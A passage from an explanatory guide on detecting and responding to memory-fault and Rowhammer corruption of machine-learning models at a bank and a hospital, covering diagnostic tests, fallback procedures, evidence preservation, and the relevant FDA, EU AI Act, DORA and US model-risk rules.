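The second test is to move the workload to another card. If the errors stop on the old card and begin on the new one, the job is probably causing them. If they continue on the old card, the hardware is the more likely cause. The new card should be in an isolated machine with no customer data, because the bank may be giving an attacker a second target. The job also needs to run there for some time, since weak cells differ from card to card and an attacker would have to search for them again.

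For the last test, the administrator resets the card and runs an ordinary memory test with no other users on it. Errors that return suggest a defect. A clean result is harder to interpret, because a card can work normally after an attacker stops hammering it, but so can a card with an intermittent fault.

Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, a card qualifies for replacement only if it has set its row-replacement failure flag and NVIDIA's diagnostic confirms it. The diagnostic does not determine whether someone attacked the card, and the policy does not distinguish between rows lost to an attack and rows lost to wear. The bank should therefore finish its own investigation before it sends the card back.

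Comparing the damaged weights with the approved copy can help identify the cause. One changed bit could come from either a faulty cell or Rowhammer. Thousands of changed values that still look like normal weights suggest that someone could write to the memory freely.

These tests may not settle whether a burst is an attack. A careful attacker may stop as soon as an administrator moves the job, and an ordinary program can hammer a row by accident. On a shared card, it makes sense to treat an unexplained burst as a possible attack, because revoking a few passwords and setting the card aside takes little effort. On the hospital workstation, which has no co-tenants, a hardware fault is much more likely unless the logs show an unexpected login or program.

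### Decide which alarms stop the model

Switching off the model at every alarm could cost more than the attacks. Suppose the bank's backup method costs $10,000 an hour in extra fraud and lost sales, and each false alarm keeps the model off for two hours. One false alarm a month would cost $240,000 a year, ten times the $24,000 average loss from memory attacks in the earlier example with ECC off.

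A rise in corrected errors should therefore lead the bank to move other people's jobs off the card and check the model straight away. It should stop using the model if a weight check fails, if known test inputs get the wrong scores, or if the trusted copy disagrees with it. The steps are then:

1. **Stop relying on the output.** Staff need to know that the absence of a flag now means nothing.
2. **Switch to a person or a simpler rule.** The operator should have chosen and tested this backup in advance.
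3. **Preserve the evidence before resetting the card.** This includes the system logs, error counts, spare-row counts and a list of jobs with their start times. A reset puts pending row replacements into effect. If the card still responds, the operator should also copy the weights from its memory.
4. **Load the approved model on other hardware.** It should be a different machine, not just a different card, because the attacker may have root on the first one. The operator should verify the file's signature and run known test inputs before using the new copy.
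5. **Find the last good check and review the decisions made since.** The check must be one that could have detected this fault. If library code may be at fault, that means the last correct test inputs or replay, not the last matching weight hash.

If there are signs that the attacker gained root access, the operator also has to rebuild the machine and revoke every password or key stored on it. The review should then start from the last good result recorded on another machine.

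### The hospital's response

Suppose the hospital runs its 200 known scans at 6 a.m. each day. Monday's results are normal, but on Tuesday the model misses most of the collapsed lungs. The model has read up to 100 real X-rays since Monday's check, and about two of those patients probably have a collapsed lung.

The department switches off the triage software's flags and tells its radiologists, who then read scans in order of arrival, except those the referring doctor has marked urgent. Some urgent cases will wait longer, but the hospital can work this way for days because the software was never allowed to remove a scan from the queue.

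An administrator unplugs the workstation from the network but leaves it on to preserve the evidence in its memory. The vendor then runs the approved model on another machine, which can process all 100 scans in under four minutes at two seconds each. If the model flags a scan that nobody has read, the scan goes to a radiologist at once, because the hospital can still prevent harm to that patient.

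If a radiologist has already read a scan, the final report should mention the collapsed lung. The hospital needs to find out whether the missing flag delayed treatment and, if it did, contact the patient's doctor. If the hospital had no second machine, the radiologists could review the scans by hand, starting with the unread ones.

### The bank's response

The bank cannot wait for days. It should keep a verified copy of the fraud model ready on a machine that contractors cannot use, and have a simple rule for the minutes before that copy takes over. For example, the rule might require extra proof of identity for payments over $300 at a merchant where the card has never been used. The bank can test the rule on last month's payments to see how much fraud it would miss and how many honest customers it would inconvenience.

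If the weight checks run once a minute and one finds a changed weight, the bank has to review up to 6,000 payments. If the weights are intact but a replay disagrees with the live model, the bank has to review every payment since the last replay known to be good. If that replay was an hour ago, there are 360,000 payments to review, and a trusted machine scoring 1,000 a second would get through them in six minutes.

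If the two sets of decisions differed for 1% of payments, staff would have 3,600 cases to review. They would start with the payments the bank wrongly approved, largest first, so that it could block the cards and contact their owners. The bank could tell customers whose payments it wrongly declined to try again.

To compare past scores with those from the trusted copy, the bank needs to save the exact inputs, the score and the model version for each payment. Some inputs come from a card's recent history, which changes with every purchase. If the bank kept only the amount and the merchant, the trusted copy would receive different inputs and might produce a different score for that reason alone. The bank also needs to protect these records as carefully as other customer data.

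### What medical-device law requires

In the US, the main duty falls on the vendor. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, covers manufacturers that submit a "cyber device" to the FDA. Hogan Lovells quotes its central requirement as "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". That wording is broad enough to include memory attacks but does not mention them.

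In February 2026, the FDA replaced its June 2025 guidance on how to meet the requirement. DLA Piper (2026) describes this latest revision as a minor update to fit a new quality-management rule. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations are not binding, but Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, says FDA reviewers use them to judge submissions. The recommendations it lists include threat modelling and an assessment of vulnerable components.

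A vendor that sells a triage product with an RTX A4000 should therefore include Rowhammer in its threat model, and the hospital can ask to see that part of the model. A product cleared before Congress passed the law may never have gone through this review. The vendor can't leave this to NVIDIA, because NVIDIA disclaims suitability for medical use in its memory-error note and makes customers responsible for testing.

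The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation also sets general duties, without singling out flipped bits. It requires manufacturers to design device software for reliable performance and to reduce the risk from a single fault. They must specify the hardware and security measures that the software needs, and a vendor can use that specification to require ECC.

The EU's AI Act comes closer. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to faults within the system or its environment, for example through backup plans. They must also resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change the systems' output. An accidental bit flip fits the first requirement and Rowhammer fits the second, though the article names neither. Its examples of AI-specific attacks include poisoned training data and altered inputs.

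Those duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, and Cooley lists medical devices among those products. Triage software normally falls into this group because it needs an outside conformity assessment. A system already in use by that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A public hospital should ask its lawyers whether that deadline applies to it.

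### What financial rules require

The card-fraud model is mostly exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties. Slides published by the Bank of Finland list credit scoring as high-risk but make an exception for detecting financial fraud. According to Mondaq, this exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. If the bank ran a separate model to decide who gets a loan, the robustness duties would apply to that model from 2 December 2027, with the same exception for older systems that do not change.

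Since January 2025, EU banks have had duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), regardless of how the AI Act treats their models. DORA requires them to identify risks to their hardware and software, detect unusual activity, plan for recovery and report major incidents. It does not list Rowhammer, but a bank that rents out time on vulnerable cards to its own contractors would struggle to justify leaving it out of a serious risk assessment. Compliance staff should check the current text for amendments before they settle reporting deadlines.

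US regulators replaced their 2011 model-risk guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional AI models, such as the fraud model, including those bought from vendors. Under the guidance, a bank should monitor whether a model still performs as expected and may need procedures for responding to problems.

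The guidance attributes declining performance to changes in products, customers, data or markets. That list doesn't include faulty hardware or tampering, so a bank that followed it literally could respond to a flipped weight by retraining a model that didn't need it. It would be better to compare the running model with the approved copy first, which takes seconds.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. Examiners can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language-model assistant for the bank's fraud investigators. The agencies plan to ask banks about their use of generative AI, but for now each bank has to choose its own controls.
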